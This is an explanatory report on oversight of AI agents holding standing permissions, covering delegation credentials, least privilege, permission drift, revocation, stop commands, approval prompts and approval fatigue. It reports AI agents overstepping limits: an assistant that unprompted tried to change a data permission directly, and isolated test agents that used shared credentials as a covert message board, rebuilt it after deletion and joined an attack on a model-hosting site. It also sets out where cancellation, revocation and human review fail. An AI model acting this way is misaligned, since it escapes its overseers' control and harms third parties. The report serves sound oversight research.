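# Overseeing AI agents that hold standing permissions and act without continuous human review

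## What a standing permission is and whom it affects

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools that change things outside itself, such as sending a message, editing a database, paying an invoice or altering a program. An agent can send a letter itself, whereas a chatbot only drafts it and leaves a person to decide whether to send it. The legal scholar Kolt (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Governing AI Agents* between agents, which plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement, and language models on their own, which produce content when someone asks for it.

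Most current agents consist of a language model and the software around it, which Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call the harness. The model breaks a goal into smaller tasks and picks the next step. The harness keeps notes between steps and passes the model's requests to outside services, using passwords or access keys that somebody has supplied. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a model can do well on every test and still be a hazard in use if someone gave the harness wider access than the job needed.

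A standing permission gives an agent authority in advance for a whole class of actions, valid until it expires or someone withdraws it. Its scope is the set of actions, resources, people, amounts and dates it covers, for instance "refund any customer up to £30 until the end of March". When people approve actions one at a time, the agent proposes each step and waits, so they can look at the particular case before anything happens. When they grant a standing permission, they judge a description of cases before any of those cases has come up, and a mistake in the description affects every case that fits it.

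Requiring approval for each step delays the work, and people who answer many prompts tend to stop reading them. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a forum of central bankers in June 2026 that having a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic", according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*.

### How far people let agents run unattended

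The best recent survey evidence comes from finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports on a survey of British firms' use of AI, which the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator of financial firms' conduct. Of the 196 respondents, 105 answered the full survey. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 had deployed agents, but only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. Most of the agents make recommendations and leave a human to decide and act. A further 14% of firms planned to deploy agents within a year. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

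These figures cover only the firms that took part, and the sector as a whole may look different. A survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, cited by CNA, found that 52% of finance firms were using agents. The 2% probably also leaves out agents with very little freedom, such as one that may correct any bill by up to £50, because firms would not report them as broadly autonomous. Such an agent can still act thousands of times without anyone checking. The 2% is therefore decent evidence that financial firms hold back from giving agents large decisions, but weak evidence of how many small standing permissions they have granted.

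Software developers have gone further. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, reports that the share of projects showing activity by coding agents on GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Anthropic has also published the most detailed measurements of how long an agent works alone. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed each stretch of work from when Claude Code started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell back somewhat.

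New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. That seems plausible for a programmer with the session open on a screen, but it does not apply to an agent that works overnight, when nobody is there to interrupt it.

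Those timings are almost a year old, and the default has since changed. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans run by default in a mode where an automated reviewer, software that allows or blocks an action before it takes effect, replaces the permission prompt to the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, before the change, 25% of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips permission checks. Some customers leave research agents at work overnight and review the finished changes in the morning.

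The February measurements also covered a sample of nearly a million tool calls, which are single requests by an agent to use an outside tool, from customers who build their own agents on Claude. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of them. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, typically emails to customers, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Almost half the calls came from software engineering. Some of the kinds of call that scored highest for autonomy look very much like uses of standing permissions: automatic meeting reminders, monitoring email for urgent messages, and trading cryptocurrency for profit (possibly in simulation). These scored between 7.5 and 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy and no more than 2.2 for risk.

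Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only its own traffic, used Claude to classify the calls, and could not link individual calls into the longer sequences they belonged to. The last limitation matters most for standing permissions, because a risk score for a single call cannot account for a small error that the agent repeats all month.

### Delegators, deployers and affected parties

The delegator is the person or organisation whose authority the agent uses. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent and is accountable for it. A shop that runs its own refund agent is both. If a charity lets its accountancy firm's agent pay the charity's bills, the charity is the delegator and the firm is the deployer.

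An affected party is anyone whose interests an agent's action affects, whether or not they use the agent. Shi and DiFranzo give everyday examples: a coding agent's edit alters a colleague's work, a booking agent cancels another passenger's travel, and a workplace agent sends a message in an employee's name.

The person who gives the permission is often not the person who needs a remedy. Whoever delegated to the booking agent could choose whether to use it, can ask what it did, and can withdraw the permission. The other passenger, who is left without a seat, can do none of these things. Shi and DiFranzo observe that an operator may hold a complete technical record of an action while the affected person has no notice of it, no identifier to quote in a complaint, and no way to get it corrected.

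They also looked at what builders and researchers disclose. Of 63 public documents about agent systems, most of them research papers, 40 clearly showed the agent's access to tools and one clearly showed a way to challenge an action. They picked documents rich in technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and companies may have complaint procedures that they do not describe in such documents. Still, a gap this large strongly suggests that the field pays more attention to agents' access to tools than to ways of challenging their actions.

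On 30 October 2026, four British regulators, the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom, published a joint statement on agents that act for individual users. Legal 500 reports that they hold that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the deploying organisation's responsibility to comply with the law. Under the CMA's guidance on customer-facing agents, a business remains responsible when a supplier provides the agent, and should fix problems promptly, particularly when a fault may affect many people. An affected party therefore has somebody to hold responsible, but still has to find out that an agent acted and what it did.

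Lawyers use "standing" differently, to mean a person's entitlement to have a complaint or claim heard. "Right to challenge" is the clearer name for that entitlement in discussions of standing permissions.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose aims or knowledge differ from the principal's. The principal can reduce this problem by supervising closely, but that takes up the time that delegation was supposed to save. Kolt applies this theory to AI agents, along with the common law of agency, the rules that courts developed for people who act on behalf of others. The law serves as an analogy here because the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the leading American summary of agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it and not as a legal agent.

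Part of the problem is that the delegator lacks information about the agent. Before handing over a task, the delegator has limited means of knowing how an AI agent will handle an unfamiliar setting. Afterwards, it may be difficult to tell whether the agent did the job well, especially when the goal is hard to measure. A human agent has a legal duty to tell the principal important facts, but it is unclear how anyone would establish what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports this accurately.

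Another source of trouble is the discretion agents use to fill gaps in their instructions. Kolt takes the case of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The agent has to decide which platform to use, which customers to target, and how to sell to them. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a common failure, in which people leave something they care about out of the objective and the system finds a solution that pushes it to an extreme. An agent running an online business could make a profit, which is easy to measure, through practices its owner would be ashamed of.

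The law also requires a human agent to be loyal, which means acting for the principal's benefit and avoiding conflicts of interest. Kolt sees limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But private companies build these systems, and an agent could use a user's confidential information for marketing or to train new models. Kolt argues that AI agents often fail through lack of competence rather than disloyalty, as when a system mishandles an unfamiliar case. Bonuses and fines, the usual tools for keeping human agents in line, do little to prevent such mistakes. They would work on software only if a designer made it value money for itself, which would create the conflict of interest that the law tries to prevent.

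Sub-delegation, in which an agent passes some of its authority to another agent or service, complicates this further. Under common law, an agent may normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. An AI agent can start other agents mid-task. Kolt asks whether those agents should report only to the agent that created them or also to the human at the top, who is likely to know least about what they are doing.

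Speed makes these problems worse because it removes the chance to correct course. An employer who cannot write perfect instructions can still read a new clerk's first few letters and correct any misunderstanding, because the clerk works slowly. An agent that misreads a rule can apply the misreading to every matching account before anyone has checked the first one. Kolt cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for people to intervene before the action is complete. Wiener thought people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into such a machine is the one they want. Under a standing permission, that means getting the scope right beforehand and checking the results afterwards, since the delegator has given up most of the oversight in between.

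The principal-agent problem, however, mainly concerns harm to the principal. An agent could be perfectly informed, obedient and loyal to its principal and still harm other people, sometimes to the principal's profit. Kolt argues that AI agents should serve a wider set of interests than those of their direct users, because their widespread use is likely to harm third parties. How to achieve this is a harder question, which a case with fixed numbers can help to answer.

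### The example of a landlord's agent

The case is invented. A large landlord uses an AI agent to adjust the charges on tenants' accounts, and is both delegator and deployer. The tenants are the affected parties. Under a standing permission the agent may make any adjustment of up to £50 without asking anyone, and it makes 20,000 adjustments a month. It has two faults:

- In 2.5% of cases it wrongly adds £4 to the charge. Each error falls on a different tenant, so 500 tenants pay £4 too much every month.
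- About once a month, separately from the adjustments, it starts one eviction notice that nothing justifies.

The £4 error is common and small, and it falls well within the £50 limit, so the agent never has to stop and ask. Lawyers and economists would call this diffuse harm, which is spread over many people who each lose too little, or know too little, to complain. The eviction notice is rare but serious, since a tenant may lose a home over it. A limit in pounds cannot prevent it, because a notice has no amount to check against the limit.

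The landlord also has more reason to want the wrongful eviction notice found than the £4 error. The notice can lead to a dispute, legal costs and an empty flat, while the error brings in money. The tenant who receives the notice will almost certainly object, but most of the 500 may never check the line on the bill, so a landlord who waits for complaints could go on collecting the £4 for years without knowing anything was wrong.

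## How permissions are granted, limited and withdrawn

The landlord tells the agent in ordinary language that it may adjust any tenant's charge by up to £50 without asking. To enforce this, the billing system needs to know which program is calling, whose authority it is using, and whether this particular adjustment falls within what that person allowed. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) uses three terms for this. Authentication confirms who is making a request. Authorisation determines what that party may do. Auditability means that everyone involved can check that nobody has altered the credentials and claims behind an action.

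Confirming who an agent is does not establish what it is allowed to do. The landlord's agent can log in with a valid key and still have no authority to start an eviction.

### Delegation credentials

South and colleagues build on two standards already in wide use. OAuth 2.0 lets a person allow one online service to use their data at another, and the access continues while the person is offline. For instance, a calendar can read flight details from an airline's site. OpenID Connect adds a way to check who the person is.

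Under their proposal, the delegator logs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms users' identities, and registers the agent there. The delegator then signs a delegation token, a small digital document that refers to one document identifying the delegator and another describing the agent. When the agent contacts the billing system, it presents the token, and the billing system checks the signature and both references before doing anything else. For the landlord, the token might contain the following:

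| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | The charges agent, with its own identifier |
| Delegator | The head of rents, acting for the landlord |
| Scope | Change charges on tenants' accounts, by up to £50 each |
| Expiry | 31 March |
| Revocation address | Where the billing system checks whether the landlord has withdrawn the token |
| Log address | Where the billing system records what the agent did |

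The usual shortcut is to let the agent use a powerful shared account. Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for companies, writes in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* that the log then shows only that an administrator's account made a change, so an investigator cannot tell who wanted it or whether anyone approved it.

How identity standards should apply to agents is still under discussion. In February 2026, a draft from the US standards agency NIST proposed a project to demonstrate how to apply them and asked for comments by 2 April (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026).

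A valid token is also useless if the service refuses to deal with agents. A landlord can admit an agent to a billing system they own, but they cannot make a bank accept it. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether an account holder may use an agent. If the platform decides, it can protect its security and its other users, but it can also shut out an agent after people have spent money building it, which discourages development. If the user decides, the agent's provider does not bear all the losses that its mistakes cause others. Zhang and Xu favour certification, under which a platform would have to admit any agent that meets checkable requirements, including that the user can withdraw its access, and could refuse any other. They support this with an economic model and simulations using parameter values they chose, so the case for certification is still theoretical.

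### Least privilege

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks (what the agent may do) from limits on resources (which data, tools and services it may touch). They recommend starting with resources, because an administrator can list the permitted ones and ordinary software can enforce the list. Tasks are more open-ended, and a plain-language instruction such as "do not reveal sensitive data" depends on the model interpreting it as intended. As a compromise, they propose that the delegator describe the limits in plain language, a language model translate them into formal rules, and the delegator correct the rules before they take effect. They leave testing the translation's reliability to later work.

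Least privilege easily prevents the agent from issuing the landlord's eviction notices. The agent does not need the notices system to adjust charges, and without access to it, the agent cannot start an eviction, however badly it reasons. The £4 error is much harder to prevent this way because the agent must be able to change charges by £4 to do its job.

A limit per action also does little to restrict the total. At £50 each, 20,000 adjustments a month come to £1 million, and the monthly overcharge of £2,000 is 0.2% of that. The landlord could also cap the monthly total, but a cap tight enough to catch £2,000 would probably halt legitimate work too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists bounds on aggregation (limits on the combined effect of separately permitted actions) among the main unsolved problems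 in the field.

The limit also has to be enforced where the agent cannot bypass it. Vuppala's team was testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly, although nobody had told it to.

This is an example of what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program to use its privileges for the wrong party. Vuppala proposes giving the agent a connection that can only look up permissions, and keeping the power to change them in a separate service whose credential the agent never sees. An attempt by the agent to change permissions then fails, whether a deadline, a misleading document or the agent's own reasoning prompted it.

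Surapani and colleagues generalise this into a rule that a system should decide whether to authorise an agent each time it calls a tool. They argue that a check at login is too early because the person who set the task, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different parties.

### Passing authority on

An agent that hands part of its job to another agent has to give it some authority, and the safe amount is usually less than its own. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes that each handover grant access only to the resources the sub-task needs, which could be as narrow as read-only access to particular rows of a database. With access this restricted, an attacker who takes over an agent at the end of a chain gains very little.

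Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe a running system that enforces such narrowing. When a parent agent *p* starts a child agent *c*, the child's scope must satisfy

Scope(*c*) ⊆ Grant(*c*) ∩ Scope(*p*),

where Grant(*c*) is whatever the administrator allows that kind of agent to do. The child can do only things that appear both in the administrator's list and in the parent's scope. Suppose the landlord's charges agent may read accounts and adjust charges, and it calls on a correspondence agent which the administrator allows to read accounts and issue notices. The overlap is reading accounts. The charges agent therefore cannot obtain an eviction notice by asking a better-equipped colleague for one.

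Tomašev and colleagues also propose meta-permissions, which would restrict which agents may pass authority on. An agent may be good at its own work and still be a poor judge of whether another agent is competent or trustworthy. In that case it would have to ask an outside verifier to approve the handover.

These rules limit what agents are allowed to do, but they do not ensure the quality of the information that agents pass to each other. If the charges agent sends a wrong balance to an agent that writes reminder letters, the letters will be wrong even though both agents stayed within their permissions.

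### Standing permissions and short-lived access

Tomašev and colleagues propose matching the kind of permission to the stakes. For routine, low-stakes work that is easy to reverse, an agent would receive a standing permission based on attributes a service can verify, such as its organisation, a current safety certificate or a good enough reputation score. For high-stakes work, such as in healthcare, it would receive access only when a task requires it and only until the task ends, with a human's approval where appropriate.

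Applied to the landlord, this would give the agent a standing permission for charges and make it ask about every eviction notice. That seems sensible for the notices. But the standing permission could leave overcharges like the £4 error uncorrected, because even a routine, small charge that is easy to refund won't be refunded if nobody notices the mistake.

Many security specialists would rather avoid standing access because a thief, or an agent that has misread its instructions, could use the credential at any time. Vuppala's advice is to "delegate a task, not a role." In his example, an employee called Emily asks an assistant to get her access to a dashboard. She confirms one exact request, the receiving system accepts it once, and the authority expires if the assistant does not use it. If the connection drops and the assistant sends the same request again, the system returns the original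 tracking number instead of creating a second request.

Under that approach, a member of staff who spent ten seconds confirming each of the landlord's 20,000 adjustments would spend about 56 hours a month on the work, and would probably soon start approving the prompts unread. The landlord could instead let software issue a single-use credential for each adjustment that satisfies a written rule. This adds little time to each action, but somebody has to build and maintain the issuing service, and the agent must stop whenever the service is down.

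The two positions are closer than they look, because the written rule is itself a standing permission. A landlord can keep a standing rule and still give the agent only short-lived credentials under it. A stolen credential is then nearly useless, and each new one requires a check against the current rule. But short-lived credentials can't correct a bad rule, so the £4 error would still go through 500 times a month, each time with a new credential.

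### How permissions widen unnoticed

Permissions tend to grow after someone grants them. A user who is tired of prompts clicks "always allow", and the software saves a rule that covers cases the user has never seen. An administrator who cannot list every legitimate action writes a broad rule that also allows some that are not legitimate. A developer gives the landlord's agent access to the notices system for a week, to test whether it can tell which tenants have an open dispute. Nobody removes that access afterwards, so the agent can now start evictions, even though no one decided to allow this.

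Agents can use access granted for one purpose to do something else. Zhan and colleagues describe an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests with agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. The agents legitimately held shared credentials for a package repository, a store of software components, and they used it as a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and about 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

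A permission can also become too wide while its wording stays the same, because the agent that holds it has changed. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, sort such changes into six overlapping classes:

- The agent gets a new model, new instructions or new memories.
- It gains a tool or a credential, or an existing tool starts working differently.
- It starts using other agents.
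- Its task enters a phase with heavier consequences, for example when it moves from drafting a letter to sending it.
- Text from an outside source, such as a tenant's email, ends up in its memory and guides later actions.
- The controls around it weaken, for example because someone switches off a log.

The change of phase is particularly easy to miss because the agent and its tools may be the same before and after. A broad permission gives every later version of the agent more authority than it needs, while a narrow one eventually blocks useful work or brings back the constant prompts for approval.

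Zhang and Zhang's answer is to let the agent earn authority under a fixed ceiling. When the landlord grants the permission, it sets a ceiling *B* that only a new grant can raise, and a smaller amount of authority to begin with. Suppose the ceiling is £50 and the agent starts at £10. The landlord's system may reduce the limit at any time and for any reason, but may raise it only on evidence that the grant specifies. Whatever the system proposes, a monitor outside the agent's control applies

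*P* = *P*(proposed) ∩ *B*,

so that the authority in force, *P*, never exceeds the ceiling. A proposal of £30 goes through if the evidence supports it, and a proposal of £80 comes out as £50 at most.

The grant also lists the kinds of change after which it remains valid. The landlord might accept a new letter template but not a new model. After any other change, the monitor suspends the permission before the next action, however small.

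Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent's actions cannot have effects beyond the ceiling if four conditions hold. Every action that matters must pass through the monitor, the monitor must know everything a request will actually do, any authority the agent passes on must also stay under a ceiling, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the monitor. The proof is short because the effects lie within the request, the request within the active authority, and the active authority within the ceiling. Meeting the conditions is difficult, especially knowing what a request will do. Zhang and Zhang have not yet measured how often permissions go stale in practice, or how often their system would suspend an agent needlessly.

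They object to schemes that let good performance raise the ceiling, since an agent often produces the test results and task histories that count in its favour. The same worry applies to increases below the ceiling. If the landlord raised the limit whenever complaints stayed low, it could rise from £10 to £50 while the agent overcharged 500 tenants a month by £4 each, because people rarely complain about so small an amount. It would be safer to base increases on an independent check of the accounts.

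We still know little from experiments about whether an agent's authority can safely grow. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar scheme with a ceiling on authority. In its tests, authority shrank when market conditions changed and recovered afterwards, but the tests did not separately examine growth in general. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026), a simulated agent moves among six levels of authority according to a score that adds weighted measures of trust and stability and subtracts a weighted measure of risk. The weights are design choices that nobody has calibrated against real agents, and the levels do not correspond to concrete permissions.

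### Why a stop command may leave work running

Tomašev and colleagues want the system to withdraw permissions automatically when an agent's reputation score drops suddenly or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour. The system would then cancel every active token down the delegation chain, though this does not necessarily stop the work.

Suppose the landlord discovers the £4 error at six in the evening. The agent has already placed 300 adjustments in a queue for the overnight billing run. The landlord can do three obvious things, and the queue may survive all of them:

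- It can cancel the task. The agent's software acknowledges the request, but the queue belongs to the billing system, which has already accepted the adjustments.
- It can revoke the token. The billing system checked the token when the adjustments arrived and may not check it again before applying them.
- It can end the agent's process. The queue is on a different machine and does not need the process any more.

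Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, make the general argument that each step in revoking an agent's authority establishes something useful about one part of the system, but none shows that the withdrawn authority can no longer have effects. Credentials that the agent derived from the original token, scheduled jobs and reservations at other companies can all remain in effect after that token is revoked.

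The common protocols do not guarantee that a cancelled task will stop. Zhan and colleagues compared the stop controls in seven frameworks and protocols. Under A2A, a protocol for handing tasks from one agent to another, a service attempts a cancellation, "but success is not guaranteed". Under MCP, which connects agents to tools, the recipient of a cancellation may ignore it.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested cancellation and timeouts in six popular frameworks for building agents. He used small programs without a language model, so that only the framework's behaviour could affect the results. In all six, he found a setup in which an action took effect after the framework had reported the task as cancelled. In three, work also finished after a reported timeout. OpenAI's Agents SDK did not allow a timeout to be set on a tool that it could not interrupt, which shows that a framework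 can avoid offering a timeout it cannot enforce.

Pausing for approval had a similar gap. Five of the frameworks can pause before an action until a human decides, but in all five, another action running in parallel could go ahead during the pause. When Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in one framework, LangGraph, all 577 actions that shared a step with the pause took effect before anyone had decided. None of the 363 actions that came after the pause in the same branch did, but a human who rejected the whole plan would be too late to stop the parallel ones.

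Khan's fix is a gate outside the framework that every action is meant to pass. The gate blocked all the failures he had measured and added about a millisecond to each change, but it cannot block an action that reaches the outside world by another route.

### Root-scoped quiescence

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol to establish that a withdrawal is complete. They call the result root-scoped quiescence, which means that nothing can still act under the root, the original grant from which all the other authority derives.

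1. The landlord makes the cut. It records in a permanent ledger that this version of the permission has ended, and from then on nobody can issue or extend authority under it. The same entry fixes the list of services and channels that the permission could reach, and the list of messages already on their way. The cut alone does not stop the 300 queued adjustments.
2. Each service puts up a fence at the point where an action becomes final. Once the billing system has done so, it rejects any adjustment that relies on the old permission, including those already in its queue. Services learn of the cut at different moments, so a few actions may slip through between the cut and a fence. The service issues a receipt for each of these and confirms that it cannot lead to anything further.
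3. The protocol accounts for work in transit. Every message between services has a unique identifier, and the protocol matches it with exactly one ending: the recipient accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired. Otherwise the billing system could truthfully report that it had nothing left to send and the letter service that it had received nothing, while a letter was travelling between them.
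4. A verifier combines the reports and returns a verdict. "Quiescent" means that every service has put up its fence and every piece of work is accounted for. "Not quiescent" means that the verifier has found something that can still act, or an action that got past a fence. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory. However much time passes, the verifier never converts a missing answer into success.

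The protocol can also let work continue if it has another valid basis. If the repairs department has separately authorised the same letter-writing agent, a letter can still go out on that department's authority, provided that authority is sufficient by itself and the system records the switch. If the letter needed both authorisations, it cannot be sent.

Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases. They had registered the correct outcomes in a separate checking program, which confirmed all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified. The most informative cases applied different controls to the same already scheduled action. With only a cancellation, the action took effect in both runs, even though the worker had already acknowledged the cancellation. With a cut but no fence, it took effect again. With both a cut and a fence, the service rejected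 the action in both runs. It also rejected the action after a restart and when a process tried to act on outdated information.

The tests are good evidence that the fence is responsible for the results and that the program follows its design. They are much weaker evidence about real withdrawals of permission, because they ran locally with dummy actions and involved no outside company.

The assumptions are also demanding. All new authority must go through one ledger, the list of services must be complete, each service must be able to put up a fence and list its outstanding work, and nobody may forge the records. If a service has no fence, no reliable expiry and no way to query its work, the verdict stays "indeterminate", possibly permanently. A landlord could probably meet these conditions in a billing system they control, but a small firm that relies on a dozen outside services would need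 all of them to cooperate.

### When a credential can only expire

If a service can neither fence off an agent nor check for withdrawn tokens, the delegator has to wait for the agent's credential to expire. At 30 actions a minute, an agent with a one-hour credential can take up to 1,800 more actions after the delegator decides to stop it. A five-minute credential lowers that limit to 150.

These figures are worst cases, in which the decision comes just after the agent has received a new credential. If the decision comes at a random moment, the averages are half as large, 900 and 75. At the landlord's error rate of 2.5%, the worst cases would produce 45 wrong charges (£180 in total) with the hour-long credential and about four (£15) with the five-minute one.

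The shorter credential must be renewed twelve times an hour, and if the renewal service fails for more than five minutes, the agent stops. That risk seems well worth taking for a batch of rent adjustments, but it might not be for an agent that monitors a boiler.

Like revocation, expiry does not stop work already in a queue if the agent needed the credential only to put it there. Zhu and Wang therefore accept expiry as proof only when it also covers the work started with the credential and the services' clocks are reliable enough.

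### What withdrawal cannot undo

Withdrawing an agent's authority does not correct information that other agents have already taken from it. Zhan and colleagues showed this in a smart-home system where one agent wrote a faulty schedule and an assistant read it. They raised an alert 15 seconds after the assistant started work. When the faulty schedule was then blocked at its source, the assistant still sent all 13 remaining wrong commands to a lamp. Shutting down the assistant protected the lamp but also ended the service.

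The Airlock system records which agent has read what, and on an alert it stops only the actions that the bad data has reached. It blocked all the wrong lamp commands and left an unrelated automation running. However, it could not repair the assistant's memory, and the assistant gave no correct answers after the late alert. In a larger test with 63 agents, only one run in 22 stayed free of faulty actions after the alert, because the records took too long to reach the central controller.

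Software that offers a rollback usually restores the agent's own state, meaning its notes and its place in the task, but does not undo the agent's effects on the outside world. Zhan and colleagues report that LangGraph, for example, can return to an earlier point and rerun every later step. Repeating a step may do damage. Khan found that when he resumed paused tasks in LangGraph, an action that had already taken effect took effect again.

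Zhu and Wang likewise exclude from their guarantee any action that a service accepted before its fence was in place, any information that someone has already seen, and any physical consequence. They treat compensation as separate work that needs its own authorisation. If the landlord withdraws the permission after three months, tenants' accounts will already contain 1,500 wrong charges worth £6,000, mixed in with 60,000 adjustments. Somebody has to find them, and whoever makes the refunds needs fresh authority to change the accounts. Three tenants will also have received eviction notices. If one of them has already moved out, the landlord can cancel the notice but cannot undo the months the tenant has spent out of the home.

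## Human approval and automated review of single actions

The landlord can prevent a wrongful eviction notice by keeping the agent out of the notices system or by having each action checked before it takes effect. Either a person answers an approval prompt, or an automated reviewer, usually a second AI model, decides without waiting for a person. Both can at least check whether a particular charge makes sense, which the £50 limit can't do.

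### What an approval prompt tells people

People can judge an action only by what the approval prompt shows them. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show one raw command on a single line. Such a command may reveal little about its effects. Running a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it allows whatever the script's code does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports fall into both groups).

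An accurate approval prompt can still mislead if it describes only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine. The user would have to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

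In one study, 80 volunteers each decided on six harmless and six harmful requests, using one of four prompt designs (20 volunteers per design). Volunteers who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of the harmful requests. Those whose prompt restated the original instruction and spelled out the combined effect of the agent's steps approved 24%. A plain log of the same facts lowered the figure to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from the extra information. The remaining difference between 32.5% and 24% could be chance.

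Better prompts also take longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds with the best design and 16 with the shortest. At 33 seconds each, checking the landlord's 20,000 adjustments would take about 184 hours a month, compared with 56 hours at ten seconds each. The volunteers in the study made only 12 decisions each.

### Approval fatigue

People who see frequent prompts can stop paying attention to them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. This high rate does not prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may well read plans more carefully, because a plan describes the work in ordinary language and one decision covers many steps. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety,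 such as wanting a different design.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work rather than from growing trust.

Many users avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule by hand that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules are very broad. Some allow any command, and many more allow any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

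### The August 2026 study

Anthropic's August study measured how well people review commands when one of them is dangerous. Through a research vendor, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

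The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the fall, though people who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start.

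Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that testers blocked only 6 that the reviewer allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the reviewer could veto a command, together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% with the reviewer alone to 89.6%. If people had caught the reviewer's misses at the same rate as dangerous commands in general, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 it missed. They caught 6, which suggests that commands that were hard for the reviewer tended to be hard for people too.

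The result depends heavily on whether a person can overrule the reviewer or only add a second veto. If the reviewer had only raised warnings and the testers had made the same decisions, they would have overruled it 800 times, and only 137 dangerous commands would have been stopped. In practice, people would probably look harder at a rare warning than at another routine prompt.

### When people do better

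*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that human reviewers did much better under easier conditions. The study's 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

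The prompts described everyday actions in plain language, and there were only 18, so fatigue had little time to set in. The actions were also mostly milder than the commands in Anthropic's study, and people may have wanted some of them. For example, most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport. The two percentages therefore don't measure the same skill, but they suggest that prompts work better when they are few and easy to understand.

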